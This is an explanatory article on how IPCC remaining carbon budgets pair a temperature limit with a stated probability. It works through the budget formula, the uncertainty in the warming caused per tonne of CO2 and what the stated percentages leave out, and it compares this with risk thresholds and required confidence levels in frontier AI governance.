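# Probabilistic carbon budgets as a precedent for AI risk limits with stated confidence levels

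## Limits, probabilities and the problem they address

Many rules for dangerous activities set a limit, such as a maximum dose of radiation or a maximum load on a bridge. Such a limit is easy to apply when someone can measure the quantity before acting. It is much harder to apply when the effect arrives years later, or depends on a system that nobody fully understands, because no one can be sure whether a particular action will breach it. A rule against every action that might breach the limit would forbid almost everything, but a rule against only those actions certain to breach it would forbid almost nothing until it was too late.

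One answer is to add a second number to the rule, which sets how sure people must be that the limit will hold. Engineers and economists call such a rule a chance constraint. For an uncertain outcome X, a limit L and a probability p, it requires people to act so that P(X ≤ L) ≥ p, meaning that the chance of staying within the limit is at least p. Somebody has to choose p, the required confidence, because measurement cannot supply it.

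The best-known public limit of this form is the remaining carbon budget, the net amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit from a stated date while keeping global warming below a given temperature with a given probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, publishes these budgets with their probabilities. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they want to cap the risk of a catastrophe but have no reliable way to measure it. The carbon budget is therefore a precedent worth examining, including where it does not apply to AI.

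### From a temperature to an amount of CO2

The temperature limits come from the Paris Agreement of 2015. In the text published by the UK Government, the parties aim to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The IPCC measures warming from the 1850–1900 average. "Well below" suggests a margin of safety, but governments did not specify how large it should be or how sure they wanted to be of staying under either temperature.

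Governments also cannot control temperature directly, but they can more or less control emissions. In the decision that adopted the agreement, the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention under which countries negotiate, already noted a "significant gap" between the emissions that countries' pledges implied for 2020 and the emission pathways consistent with the temperature limits. Identifying such a gap requires first converting degrees into tonnes of emissions.

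For CO2 the conversion is simple because the gas accumulates. Land and oceans take up a little over half of what people emit each year, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. Warming therefore follows the total amount of CO2 ever emitted much more closely than it follows the emissions of any one year. According to the *Summary for Policymakers* by Allan, Arias and colleagues, which opens the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate, each 1,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2 raises global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Climate scientists call this ratio the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions, or TCRE.

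People emitted about 2,390 gigatonnes of CO2 between 1850 and 2019. Multiplying that by the best estimate of the TCRE gives about 1.1°C of warming, close to the 1.07°C of human-caused warming that Allan and colleagues estimate for 2010–2019. The figures are this close because aerosols (small particles, largely from air pollution, that reflect sunlight) have so far roughly offset the warming from methane and other greenhouse gases. This may not continue, so every budget has to include an assumption about non-CO2 warming.

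Under the near-linear relation, a tonne of CO2 emitted in 1950 counts about as much as a tonne emitted today, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on cumulative emissions. That total keeps growing until net emissions reach zero, so any temperature limit, however lenient, implies net zero CO2 emissions at some date. The IPCC applies the relation only while net emissions are positive, because there is little evidence on how well the same ratio would hold if people removed more CO2 from the air than they emitted.

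### The parts of a budget statement

If scientists knew the TCRE and future non-CO2 warming exactly, each temperature limit would have one budget. According to the IPCC, an estimate has to come with a probability because scientists know neither precisely. A complete statement of a remaining carbon budget therefore has three parts: the temperature limit, the chance of staying below it (the avoidance probability), and an amount of CO2 counted from a stated date.

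The IPCC gave these amounts in 2021, in gigatonnes of CO2 from the beginning of 2020:

| Temperature limit | 17% chance | 33% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7°C | 1,450 | 1,050 | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

In each row of the table, the budget shrinks as the required chance of staying below the temperature limit rises. For 1.5°C, moving from an even chance to a two-in-three chance reduces the budget by 100 gigatonnes of CO2, about two and a half years of emissions at the 2021 rate of roughly 40 gigatonnes a year. The table lists 900 gigatonnes twice, because emitting that much would give an 83 percent chance of staying below 2°C and a 17 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. A budget of 900 gigatonnes therefore means little unless the temperature limit and the probability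 are stated with it.

The date matters just as much, because each year of emissions shrinks the budget. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts the remaining budget for a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at around 130 gigatonnes, or about three years of current emissions. National Sustainability News' *Three years of carbon budget left* dates that figure from the start of 2026. Six years of emissions explain roughly two thirds of the fall from 500 gigatonnes, and revised estimates account for the rest.

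In these statements, "warming" also means only human-caused warming, which is narrower than its usual meaning in the news. It leaves out the natural ups and downs of individual years, so one year above 1.5°C does not breach the limit. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years.

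Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who has worked on the IPCC's budgets since the early 2010s, gives two readings of a 50 percent budget in *A deep dive into the IPCC's updated carbon budget numbers* (2021). In the first, a policy built on the 500 gigatonnes would end above 1.5°C in one case out of two. In the second, governments are determined to stay below 1.5°C, and in one case out of two they will have to tighten their policies along the way. Only the second reading treats the budget as a plan that people can revise.

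### Likelihood, confidence and required confidence

The IPCC uses "likelihood" and "confidence" as technical terms, and neither means the confidence level a rule requires. Ordinary English does not clearly distinguish the three.

An IPCC likelihood is a probability, or a word that stands for a range of probabilities. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the scale, and the authors of the 2021 report used the same one:

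| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

Authors may add a few finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95 to 100 percent. The ranges overlap on purpose, so an outcome with a 95 percent probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy. They prefer percentages to words where the evidence allows, and the carbon budgets are stated that way. A 67 percent budget only just qualifies as "likely", while a 50 percent budget is "about as likely as not".

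Two warnings in the same guidance apply directly to budgets. People react differently to a 10 percent chance of dying and a 90 percent chance of surviving, so the guidance recommends considering both wordings. For a budget, this means considering a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C also as a 33 percent chance of exceeding it. The guidance also warns against writing "about as likely as not" to mean "we do not know", because having no evidence about a question is different from knowing that the odds are even, as with a fair coin.

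IPCC confidence deals with that second kind of situation. It rates how well founded a finding is, on five levels from "very low" to "very high". The rating is based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the sources agree. The guidance states that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically". For example, the IPCC finds that the large Atlantic current system that carries warm water north will "very likely" weaken this century, which means a probability of at least 90 percent. It also has "medium confidence" that the system will not collapse abruptly before 2100, but this rating does not imply a 50 percent, 30 percent or any other specific chance of collapse.

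According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the Fourth Assessment Report still treated confidence as part of the quantitative assessment, and the IPCC's working groups mixed the confidence and likelihood scales in different ways. The groups' co-chairs called a meeting to improve the distinction, which led to the 2010 guidance. Under that guidance, authors should give a likelihood only where their confidence in the finding is high or very high, and they need not then state the confidence rating. A percentage given without a confidence rating in an IPCC report therefore normally reflects a judgement that the evidence behind it is good.

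Whoever makes a rule chooses its required confidence. The IPCC can work out how many tonnes of CO2 go with a 50, 67 or 83 percent chance of staying within a temperature limit, but Rogelj calls the choices of temperature and likelihood normative, meaning that they depend on what people value and how much risk they will accept. Confidence in the evidence, probability and required confidence can all apply to the same piece of science. Allan and colleagues state the near-linear relation between CO2 and warming with "high confidence", which is a rating of the evidence. They state that 1,000 gigatonnes of CO2 will "likely" cause between 0.27°C and 0.63°C of warming, which is a probability. There is a required confidence only when a government, a court or a company decides to accept nothing below, say, a 67 percent chance.

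### Risk thresholds for AI

A risk threshold for AI is a stated maximum for the risk from a system, usually a probability of harm of a given severity over a given period. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper on the most capable general-purpose systems, gives this example: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Older industries have had such limits for decades. In United States aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

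Like a carbon budget, a risk threshold means little as a number alone. A figure per flight-hour can't be compared directly with a figure per plant-year, and the range of accidents that the threshold covers also matters. The United States once had a separate threshold of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with one threshold of 100 in a million for all three together, which was about as strict even though the number was more than three times as high.

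Because AI risk is hard to estimate, the companies that had published safety frameworks by 2024 relied on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers added safeguards, for example the ability to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Testing for an ability is far easier than calculating a risk. But an ability is only a proxy for risk, because the resulting harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the system, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

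Their main objection to relying directly on risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are weak. There are few past incidents, so estimates rest mostly on models and expert judgement. Researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of one in 10,000 per year for some catastrophe, and one competent team estimates the risk from a new system at one in 100,000 while another estimates it at one in 1,000. As with the uncertain limit, the threshold does not settle whether the company may proceed, because it does not state how sure one must be that the risk is below it.

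Koessler and colleagues describe this uncertainty as a trade-off between stopping systems that are safe and approving systems that are not. They suggest that a regulator who worries more about the second error should set a stricter threshold. An outsider then cannot tell how much of the threshold reflects the harm people will tolerate and how much is a margin for uncertainty. A carbon budget states the two separately, as a temperature and a probability.

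The parallel is inexact in one respect, because warming is a physical quantity while an AI risk threshold is already a probability. Scientists can estimate warming from temperature records, and in time they will know whether it passed 1.5°C. Adding a required confidence level to an AI risk threshold creates a second layer of uncertainty. For example, a rule might require at least 90 percent confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000. Here the one in 10,000 is how often the harm would occur, and the 90 percent is how far to trust that figure. That kind of trust is closer to what the IPCC rates with its five confidence terms, which it deliberately leaves without numbers.

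## Calculating a budget for a given chance

To turn a temperature limit into an amount of CO2, scientists work out how much warming remains before the limit, set aside the part that other gases will cause, and divide the rest by the warming per tonne of CO2. Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*, wrote this down as a formula, and the IPCC used their framework for its 2021 budgets. Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, write it with one more term, for CO2 that people emitted too recently to count in the estimate of past warming. In that form the remaining carbon budget B is:

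B = (L − H − N − Z) / TCRE − F − R

The calculation starts from the temperature limit (L) and subtracts the human-caused warming so far (H), the non-CO2 warming still to come (N) and the zero emissions commitment (Z), which is any further warming CO2 causes after its emissions reach net zero. Dividing the remaining degrees by the TCRE converts them into tonnes of CO2. The last step subtracts an adjustment for Earth system feedbacks (F) and the CO2 emitted since the period in which H was measured (R).

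In June 2026 Piers Forster and colleagues published new values for these terms in Earth System Science Data. For 1.5°C, with the IPCC's central value of zero for Z, they are:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Temperature limit | 1.5°C |
| H | Human-caused warming, average for 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
| N | Further non-CO2 warming | 0.10°C |
| Z | Zero emissions commitment | 0°C |
| TCRE | Warming per 1,000 gigatonnes of CO2 (median) | 0.45°C |
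| F | Earth system feedbacks | 7 gigatonnes |
| R | CO2 emitted from the middle to the end of 2016–2025 | 213 gigatonnes |

The terms in brackets leave 0.16°C of warming for CO2 to cause. At 0.45°C per 1,000 gigatonnes, that allows about 356 gigatonnes. People have already emitted 213 of these and feedbacks account for another 7, so about 136 remain. The published budget is 130 gigatonnes from the start of 2026, rounded to the nearest 10. 136 would round to 140, but the inputs are also rounded, and a difference of a few thousandths of a degree is enough to lower the result to 130.

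### What each term does

H is a ten-year average, so it is lower than the 1.37°C estimated for 2025 alone. It describes the middle of the decade, around the start of 2021, which is why R has to cover the emissions since then. The two warming figures are reasonably consistent. At the median TCRE, 213 gigatonnes of CO2 cause about 0.10°C of warming, which raises 1.24°C to 1.34°C, and non-CO2 warming since 2021 can account for most of the remaining 0.03°C.

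H must also be based on the same starting period and measure of global temperature as L. Some data sets combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at the sea surface, while others use air temperatures everywhere. According to Rogelj and colleagues, the choice of measure can change the estimated warming by about a tenth and the budget by more than 400 gigatonnes. That is three times the 2026 budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

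N depends on what people do as well as physics, so researchers take it from scenarios of future emissions in which CO2 reaches net zero. They run each scenario through a simple climate model and record how much non-CO2 warming it produces. The 2026 budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about 50 percent, nitrous oxide by about 20 percent and sulphur dioxide by about 80 percent. The cut in sulphur dioxide adds warming, because the gas forms aerosols that cool the climate. If the cuts in methane and nitrous oxide do not happen, every budget is smaller.

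Researchers differ on when to measure N. Rogelj and colleagues measure it when CO2 emissions reach net zero, because the total amount of CO2 stops growing then. Lamboll and colleagues point out that temperature may peak at a different time, and the peak determines whether warming exceeds the limit. When they measured N at the peak instead, the 1.5°C budget for a 50 percent chance fell by about 16 percent.

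Z accounts for any change in temperature after CO2 emissions reach net zero. If Z is positive, past emissions cause further warming, so the budget must be smaller. If it is negative, temperature falls slightly. Climate models disagree about the sign, and the IPCC's central estimate is zero, so Z drops out of the calculation above. The percentages in the 2026 budgets don't account for the uncertainty in Z.

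F covers processes that most climate models lack, mainly the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. The IPCC's *Global Carbon and Other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, a chapter of the 2021 report, estimates these feedbacks at 26 gigatonnes of CO2 per degree of further warming. Warming from 1.24°C to 1.5°C is a rise of 0.26°C, which gives the 7 gigatonnes in the table. The IPCC has low confidence in the exact size of the feedbacks, but the central estimate is a small part of the sum at 1.5°C.

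### From the spread of TCRE to a percentage

So far the calculation has used a single value of the TCRE and has produced a single budget. The percentages come from letting the TCRE vary. Suppose that people emit a further amount B of CO2. Warming stays within the limit if

H + N + Z + TCRE × (B + F + R) ≤ L

Everything here except the TCRE has a fixed value, so the limit holds whenever the TCRE is low enough. The chance of staying below the limit is therefore the chance that the TCRE is no higher than (L − H − N − Z) / (B + F + R). To find the budget for a 67 percent chance, scientists look up the value that the TCRE has a 67 percent chance of not exceeding, its 67th percentile, and put it into the formula:

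B(67%) = (L − H − N − Z) / TCRE(67%) − F − R

Calculating a carbon budget means solving a chance constraint for the amount of CO2. Requiring a higher chance of staying within the warming limit means using a higher percentile of the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE). This assumes more warming per tonne, so the budget is smaller.

The calculation therefore needs a probability distribution for the TCRE. Individual studies are hard to combine because they define the TCRE differently and rest on different assumptions, so the IPCC built its estimate from two better-studied quantities. The first is the warming by the time the concentration of CO2 in the air has doubled, with a best estimate of 1.8°C. The second is the share of emitted CO2 that is still in the air at that point, estimated at 53 percent. That share determines how much CO2 people would have to emit to double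 the concentration, and dividing the warming by that amount gives the TCRE.

With the uncertainty in both quantities included, the calculation gave a 90 percent chance that the TCRE lay between 1.0°C and 2.3°C per 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon (the 5th to 95th percentiles). A tonne of carbon makes about 3.66 tonnes of CO2, so this range equals 0.27°C to 0.63°C per 1,000 gigatonnes of CO2. The IPCC then judged that the calculation did not cover every part of the Earth system, so it kept the range but lowered its probability from 90 percent to "likely", which means at least 66 percent.

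This judgement leaves the median TCRE unchanged, so the budget for a 50 percent chance stays the same, but it changes all the others. If the range had kept its 90 percent label, the budgets for 67 and 83 percent chances of staying below 1.5°C would be roughly 100 and 70 gigatonnes, instead of the published 80 and 30. The experts' lower confidence in their calculation therefore cuts the 83 percent budget by more than half.

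Distributions of different shapes can fit the same range, and the IPCC chose the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Some studies based on observations support a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of high values, but the IPCC found that its own combined evidence did not. The IPCC estimated that a lognormal distribution would have raised the 2021 budgets by 12 percent at a 50 percent chance and by 2 or 3 percent at 83 and 17 percent. The normal distribution allows a negative TCRE, which would mean that CO2 cools the planet. Lamboll and colleagues put the probability of this at less than 1 percent, and replacing the negative values with very small positive ones changed their 1.5°C budgets by less than 10 gigatonnes.

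With the range and the shape settled, anyone can approximately reproduce the 2026 budgets for 1.5°C. If the range from 0.27°C to 0.63°C holds the middle 66 percent of a normal distribution, its ends are the 17th and 83rd percentiles. The 67th percentile is then about 0.53°C. The remaining columns follow from the 0.16°C and the 220 gigatonnes in the earlier calculation:

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | TCRE (°C per 1,000 Gt) | 0.16°C divided by TCRE (Gt) | After subtracting 220 Gt | Published budget (Gt) |
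|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.27 | 593 | 373 | 340 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 356 | 136 | 130 |
| 67% | 0.53 | 302 | 82 | 80 |
| 83% | 0.63 | 254 | 34 | 30 |

The results for 67 and 83 percent round to the published budgets. The result for 17 percent is about 370 gigatonnes, compared with the published 340. Part of the gap comes from reading the "likely" range as covering 66 percent of the distribution. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the IPCC describes the range as one standard deviation either side of the mean, which covers 68 percent of a normal distribution. Using that definition raises the 17th percentile to about 0.28°C and lowers the budget to about 350 gigatonnes. Rounding can explain the rest. If the warming left for CO2 is 0.157°C instead of 0.16°C, the four budgets are 340, 130, 80 and 30 gigatonnes.

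Reading a budget off a percentile works because only one term varies. If several terms are uncertain, researchers simulate them. Lamboll and colleagues drew 10 million sets of values for the TCRE, the zero emissions commitment and the feedbacks, calculated a budget from each set, and sorted the results.

### Why the budgets are unevenly spaced

Earth System Science Data gives the following budgets for three of the temperature limits, in gigatonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026. The percentages reflect uncertainty in the TCRE alone.

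| Temperature limit | 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 480 | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.7°C | 1,210 | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

The budgets are spaced unevenly around the 50 percent budget, even though the distribution of the TCRE is symmetric. In the 2°C row, the 17 percent budget is 750 gigatonnes above the 50 percent budget, while the 83 percent budget is only 360 below it. The formula divides by the TCRE, so a decrease in the TCRE raises the budget by more than an equal increase lowers it.

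A TCRE below the median enlarges the budget by much more than one equally far above the median reduces it. At the median TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 gigatonnes of CO2, one degree of warming corresponds to about 2,220 gigatonnes. If the TCRE is 0.18°C lower, a degree corresponds to about 3,700 gigatonnes, nearly 1,500 more. If it is 0.18°C higher, a degree corresponds to about 1,590 gigatonnes, only about 630 less.

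Raising the chance of staying below a temperature limit reduces the budget by fewer tonnes at the high-probability end of the table. Going from a 17 to a 33 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C reduces the budget by 130 gigatonnes, while going from 67 to 83 percent, also a step of 16 points, reduces it by 50. But the second step is a much larger proportional cut, because it removes more than half of an 80-gigatonne budget. At 2°C, going from 67 to 83 percent removes only about a fifth.

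Both L and N change between rows of the table. The supplement to *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* lists more expected non-CO2 warming for higher temperature limits. In scenarios that allow more total warming, people also tend to cut non-CO2 emissions less. The N of 0.10°C in the 1.5°C calculation therefore doesn't apply to the other rows. Working backwards from the published medians gives an N of about 0.13°C for 1.7°C and 0.18°C for 2°C. Using 0.10°C for the 2°C row would give a 50 percent budget of about 1,230 gigatonnes, which is about 180 gigatonnes too high.

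### When little warming remains

The remaining 1.5°C budget is now a small difference between larger numbers, so a small percentage error in any of them can be large relative to the budget. Warming has already reached 1.24°C, and agents other than CO2 are expected to add another 0.10°C. The remaining 0.16°C corresponds to 360 gigatonnes of CO2, more than half of which people have already emitted.

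At the median TCRE, 0.01°C of warming corresponds to 22 gigatonnes of CO2, about half a year of emissions. That is 2 percent of the budget for a 50 percent chance of staying below 2°C, and 17 percent of the budget for the same chance at 1.5°C. If the true value of H were 1.30°C instead of 1.24°C, this 1.5°C budget would be zero. The likely range of human-caused warming, 1.0°C to 1.5°C, is much wider than that 0.06°C difference.

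A small revision also affects each column differently. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, isolates the effect of one revision, a new assessment of how much the world had already warmed. At the central TCRE, the revision amounted to only about 0.03°C. It raised the 33 percent budgets by about 110 gigatonnes, the 50 percent budgets by about 65 and the 67 percent budgets by about 50. The division by TCRE again explains the difference, because the same change in degrees corresponds to more tonnes when each tonne causes less warming.

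New emissions reduce the budget for every probability by the same amount. The world emits about 42 gigatonnes of CO2 a year. At that rate, the 10-gigatonne budget for a 90 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C lasted until about the end of March 2026, and the 30-gigatonne budget for an 83 percent chance until about September.

The date a budget runs out can differ from the date warming reaches 1.5°C. In Earth System Science Data, the budget for a 50 percent chance lasts about three years at current emissions, but human-caused warming reaches 1.5°C only around 2030. The budget allows for non-CO2 warming up to the time of net zero, some of which may occur after the last tonne in the budget is emitted. Any delayed effect of past CO2 can also make warming reach 1.5°C earlier or later.

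The formula can also give a negative budget, which means people have already emitted more CO2 than the chosen limit and probability allow. They would then have to remove CO2 from the air to bring warming back to the limit after exceeding it (an overshoot). For small amounts, scientists assume that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting one warms it. Some model studies find that this holds less well for larger amounts, so undoing the warming from a large excess may require removing more CO2 than the excess itself.

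## What the percentage includes and leaves out

The percentage attached to a carbon budget covers only uncertainty in how much warming a given amount of CO2 causes, known as the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE). In the 2026 budget table in Earth System Science Data, Forster and colleagues label the percentages "Avoidance probability (TCRE uncertainty only)". They add that the percentages leave out delayed warming from past CO2 and uncertainty in how the climate responds to other emissions.

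The 80 gigatonnes listed for a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C was therefore calculated with every other input set to its best estimate. The actual chance that warming will stay below 1.5°C if people emit that much is different, and depends on how many of the other uncertainties one counts. A stated probability's coverage is the set of uncertainties it includes.

### The uncertainties listed beside the budgets

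The IPCC estimated the other uncertainties in 2021 and printed most of them next to its budgets, each with its own range:

| Uncertainty | Size | Effect on the budget (Gt of CO2) | What the range stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused warming by 2010–2019 | 0.8°C to 1.3°C | ±550 | Likely range |
| Zero emissions commitment | ±0.19°C | ±420 | One standard deviation |
| Climate response to non-CO2 emissions | about ±0.1°C | at least ±220 | 90 percent range |
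| Future non-CO2 emissions | at least ±0.1°C | at least ±220 | Spread across scenarios |
| CO2 emitted from 2015 to 2019 | ±10% | ±20 | Error in emission estimates |
| Earth system feedbacks | ±97 Gt per °C | about ±42 at 1.5°C | One standard deviation |

The IPCC used its central estimate of TCRE to convert degrees into tonnes. The feedback figure is the spread per degree multiplied by the 0.43°C of warming that then remained before 1.5°C.

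The percentage covers only uncertainty about the TCRE, the warming caused per tonne of CO2 emitted. In 2021 the budget for a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C was 500 gigatonnes of CO2, and raising the required chance to 83 percent reduced it by 200. Uncertainty about past warming, which the percentage leaves out, could raise or lower the budget by 550 gigatonnes, more than the budget itself.

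The ranges also cover different probabilities, which makes them hard to compare. The ranges for past warming and the zero emissions commitment cover roughly the middle two thirds of possible values. The range for the climate's response to non-CO2 emissions covers 90 percent, and a two-thirds range would be only about ±130 gigatonnes. The range for future non-CO2 emissions has no assigned probability, and the IPCC says it is "not a formal likelihood".

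It is slightly unclear whether the 2021 percentages include the spread in the feedbacks. The column headings mention only percentiles of the TCRE, but the text describes budgets that use best estimates for everything except the TCRE and the feedbacks. Including the spread makes little difference at 1.5°C.

The IPCC does not combine all of this into one probability because some of the uncertainties depend on each other and others represent choices. It concludes only that there is "a small probability" that the 1.5°C budget is effectively zero. It has medium confidence in the budgets for this century, but would have very low confidence in them for keeping temperature stable after 2100.

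Giving percentages with only medium confidence is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's 2010 guidance, under which authors give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. The percentages make more sense as statements about the TCRE, for which the IPCC finds robust evidence. The medium confidence applies to the budgets, which also depend on the other quantities in the table.

### Attempts at wider coverage

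When Lamboll and colleagues let the zero emissions commitment and the feedbacks vary along with the TCRE, the range became much wider. Their budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C was about 250 gigatonnes from January 2023. The budget was 840 gigatonnes for a 17 percent chance and minus 170 for an 83 percent chance. Adding the uncertain response to non-CO2 emissions changed these last two figures only slightly, to 830 and minus 200.

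The supplement by Lamboll and colleagues gives a budget of 60 gigatonnes for a 66 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. At current rates, people would have emitted that much by about the middle of 2024. For 2°C, the budget is about 940 gigatonnes for a 66 percent chance and 500 for a 90 percent chance.

The IPCC also mentions an alternative method, which estimates how much of the total human influence on climate comes from agents other than CO2. Climate scientists have used it to derive the TCRE and the budget together from observed warming and past emissions, so an error in one input carries through the whole calculation. For an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, this method gives a budget of 440 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020, compared with the IPCC's 500. For a 67 percent chance, it gives 230, compared with the IPCC's 400. It also gives a 17 percent chance that the budget is below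 zero.

The integrated method can remove one uncertainty at a time. Treating past warming as exactly known raises the 67 percent budget from 230 to 290 gigatonnes, and treating only the zero emissions commitment that way raises it to 300. Uncertainty about past emissions hardly affects the remaining budget. If people have emitted more CO2 than recorded, each tonne has caused less warming, so the total budget is larger, but they have also used more of it.

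Every budget in Forster and colleagues' main table in Earth System Science Data is positive, including 30 gigatonnes for an 83 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. They report that with wider coverage, the budgets become negative for a high chance of staying below the lowest temperature limits. Whether people have already emitted too much CO2 for that 83 percent chance therefore depends on the coverage.

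### Why the zero emissions commitment matters so much

Independent errors partly cancel, because they are seldom all large in the same direction. If two such errors have standard deviations a and b, their sum has a standard deviation of √(a² + b²), so a small error adds very little to a large one. Lamboll and colleagues report a range 120 gigatonnes wide from the response to non-CO2 emissions alone. Combining that with their other, 1,010-gigatonne range should give a range about 1,017 gigatonnes wide, and their published result is 1,030.

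Uncertainty in the TCRE matters more when the calculation covers more CO2, because an error in the TCRE applies to every tonne. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the 2026 budget calculation covers about 350 gigatonnes, including emissions since 2021. The TCRE has a standard deviation of 0.18°C per 1,000 gigatonnes, so it makes the resulting warming uncertain by only 0.06°C. For 2°C, the calculation covers nearly 1,300 gigatonnes, and the uncertainty is about 0.23°C. The standard deviation of the zero emissions commitment is 0.19°C in both cases. When warming is already close to the limit, the percentages therefore include one of the smaller uncertainties and leave out larger ones.

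The zero emissions commitment can also make a budget negative more easily than the TCRE can, because the formula subtracts it from the remaining warming. Only 0.16°C of warming is left for CO2 before 1.5°C, so a commitment larger than that makes the budget negative whatever the TCRE. Dividing the 0.16°C by the TCRE gives a positive number, which can become negative only when past emissions and feedbacks are subtracted.

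Lamboll and colleagues tested this by changing the spread of the zero emissions commitment. Applying the changes they report to the 1.5°C budgets in their supplement gives these amounts, in gigatonnes from January 2023. The amounts differ from the budgets above because they come from a version of the calculation that keeps the IPCC's method.

| Standard deviation of the zero emissions commitment | 50% chance | 66% chance | 90% chance |
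|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 321 | 228 | 91 |
| 0.19°C (IPCC) | 317 | 126 | −236 |
| 0.30°C | 316 | 33 | −555 |

The 50 percent budget barely changes, because the zero emissions commitment is as likely to be negative as positive. The 90 percent budget falls by more than 300 gigatonnes at each step, because it has to allow for cases where the commitment is positive. Someone who looks only at the middle estimate could conclude that the commitment is unimportant.

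The same uncertainty changes the chances that go with the 2026 budgets. The last column below is a rough calculation that uses the IPCC's standard deviation for the zero emissions commitment and treats it as independent of the TCRE:

| Further CO2 from 2026 (Gt) | Chance of staying below 1.5°C, TCRE only | Chance with the zero emissions commitment added |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 17% | 33% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
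| 80 | 67% | 55% |
| 30 | 83% | 60% |
| 0 | about 93% | 62% |

On this calculation, even an immediate end to net CO2 emissions would give only a 62 percent chance. A rule requiring a 67 percent chance would be impossible to meet without removing CO2 from the air. Accounting for uncertainty about past warming would move the figures still closer to 50 percent.

This may be too pessimistic. The IPCC's 0.19°C describes temperature half a century after emissions stop, and the range is smaller over shorter periods. When emissions decline gradually, much of the effect occurs before net zero. But a negative commitment may arrive only after warming has peaked, too late to keep the peak below the limit. To put an upper bound on this problem, Lamboll and colleagues ignored all the negative values, which reduced the 50 percent budget by 39 percent and left the 90 percent budget unchanged.

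Links between the terms also affect the width of the range. If the TCRE is low, other agents must have caused more of the warming so far, and they will probably cause more in future. A low TCRE makes the budget larger and high non-CO2 warming makes it smaller, so counting this link should narrow the range. Aerosols are an exception. If they cool the planet strongly, CO2 must have caused more warming than it appears to have, and cleaner air will also lead to more warming later. Both effects reduce the budget, so this link widens the range. Lamboll and colleagues treat the terms as independent and describe these links as under-researched.

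### Does a policy choice belong in a probability?

Future methane emissions are a harder case because they depend largely on decisions by governments, farmers and gas companies. The 2026 budgets already assume large cuts in methane and other pollutants. According to Earth System Science Data, the budgets could be around 200 gigatonnes higher or lower depending on how well people cut non-CO2 emissions. The budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C could therefore be anywhere from minus 70 to 330 gigatonnes.

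The effect on the percentage is just as large. At the median TCRE, 200 gigatonnes of CO2 cause about 0.09°C of warming. If people emit 130 gigatonnes but sources other than CO2 add 0.19°C instead of the expected 0.10°C, the chance of staying below 1.5°C falls from 50 percent to less than 10 percent. If those sources add only 0.01°C, the chance rises above 90 percent.

Including this in the percentage would require a probability for each possible policy. The obvious source is the database of emission scenarios that researchers already use to estimate non-CO2 warming. Lamboll and colleagues used it to calculate separate 1.5°C budgets for different combinations of economic model and "storyline", a set of assumptions about population, cities and education. The budgets ranged from 80 to 490 gigatonnes.

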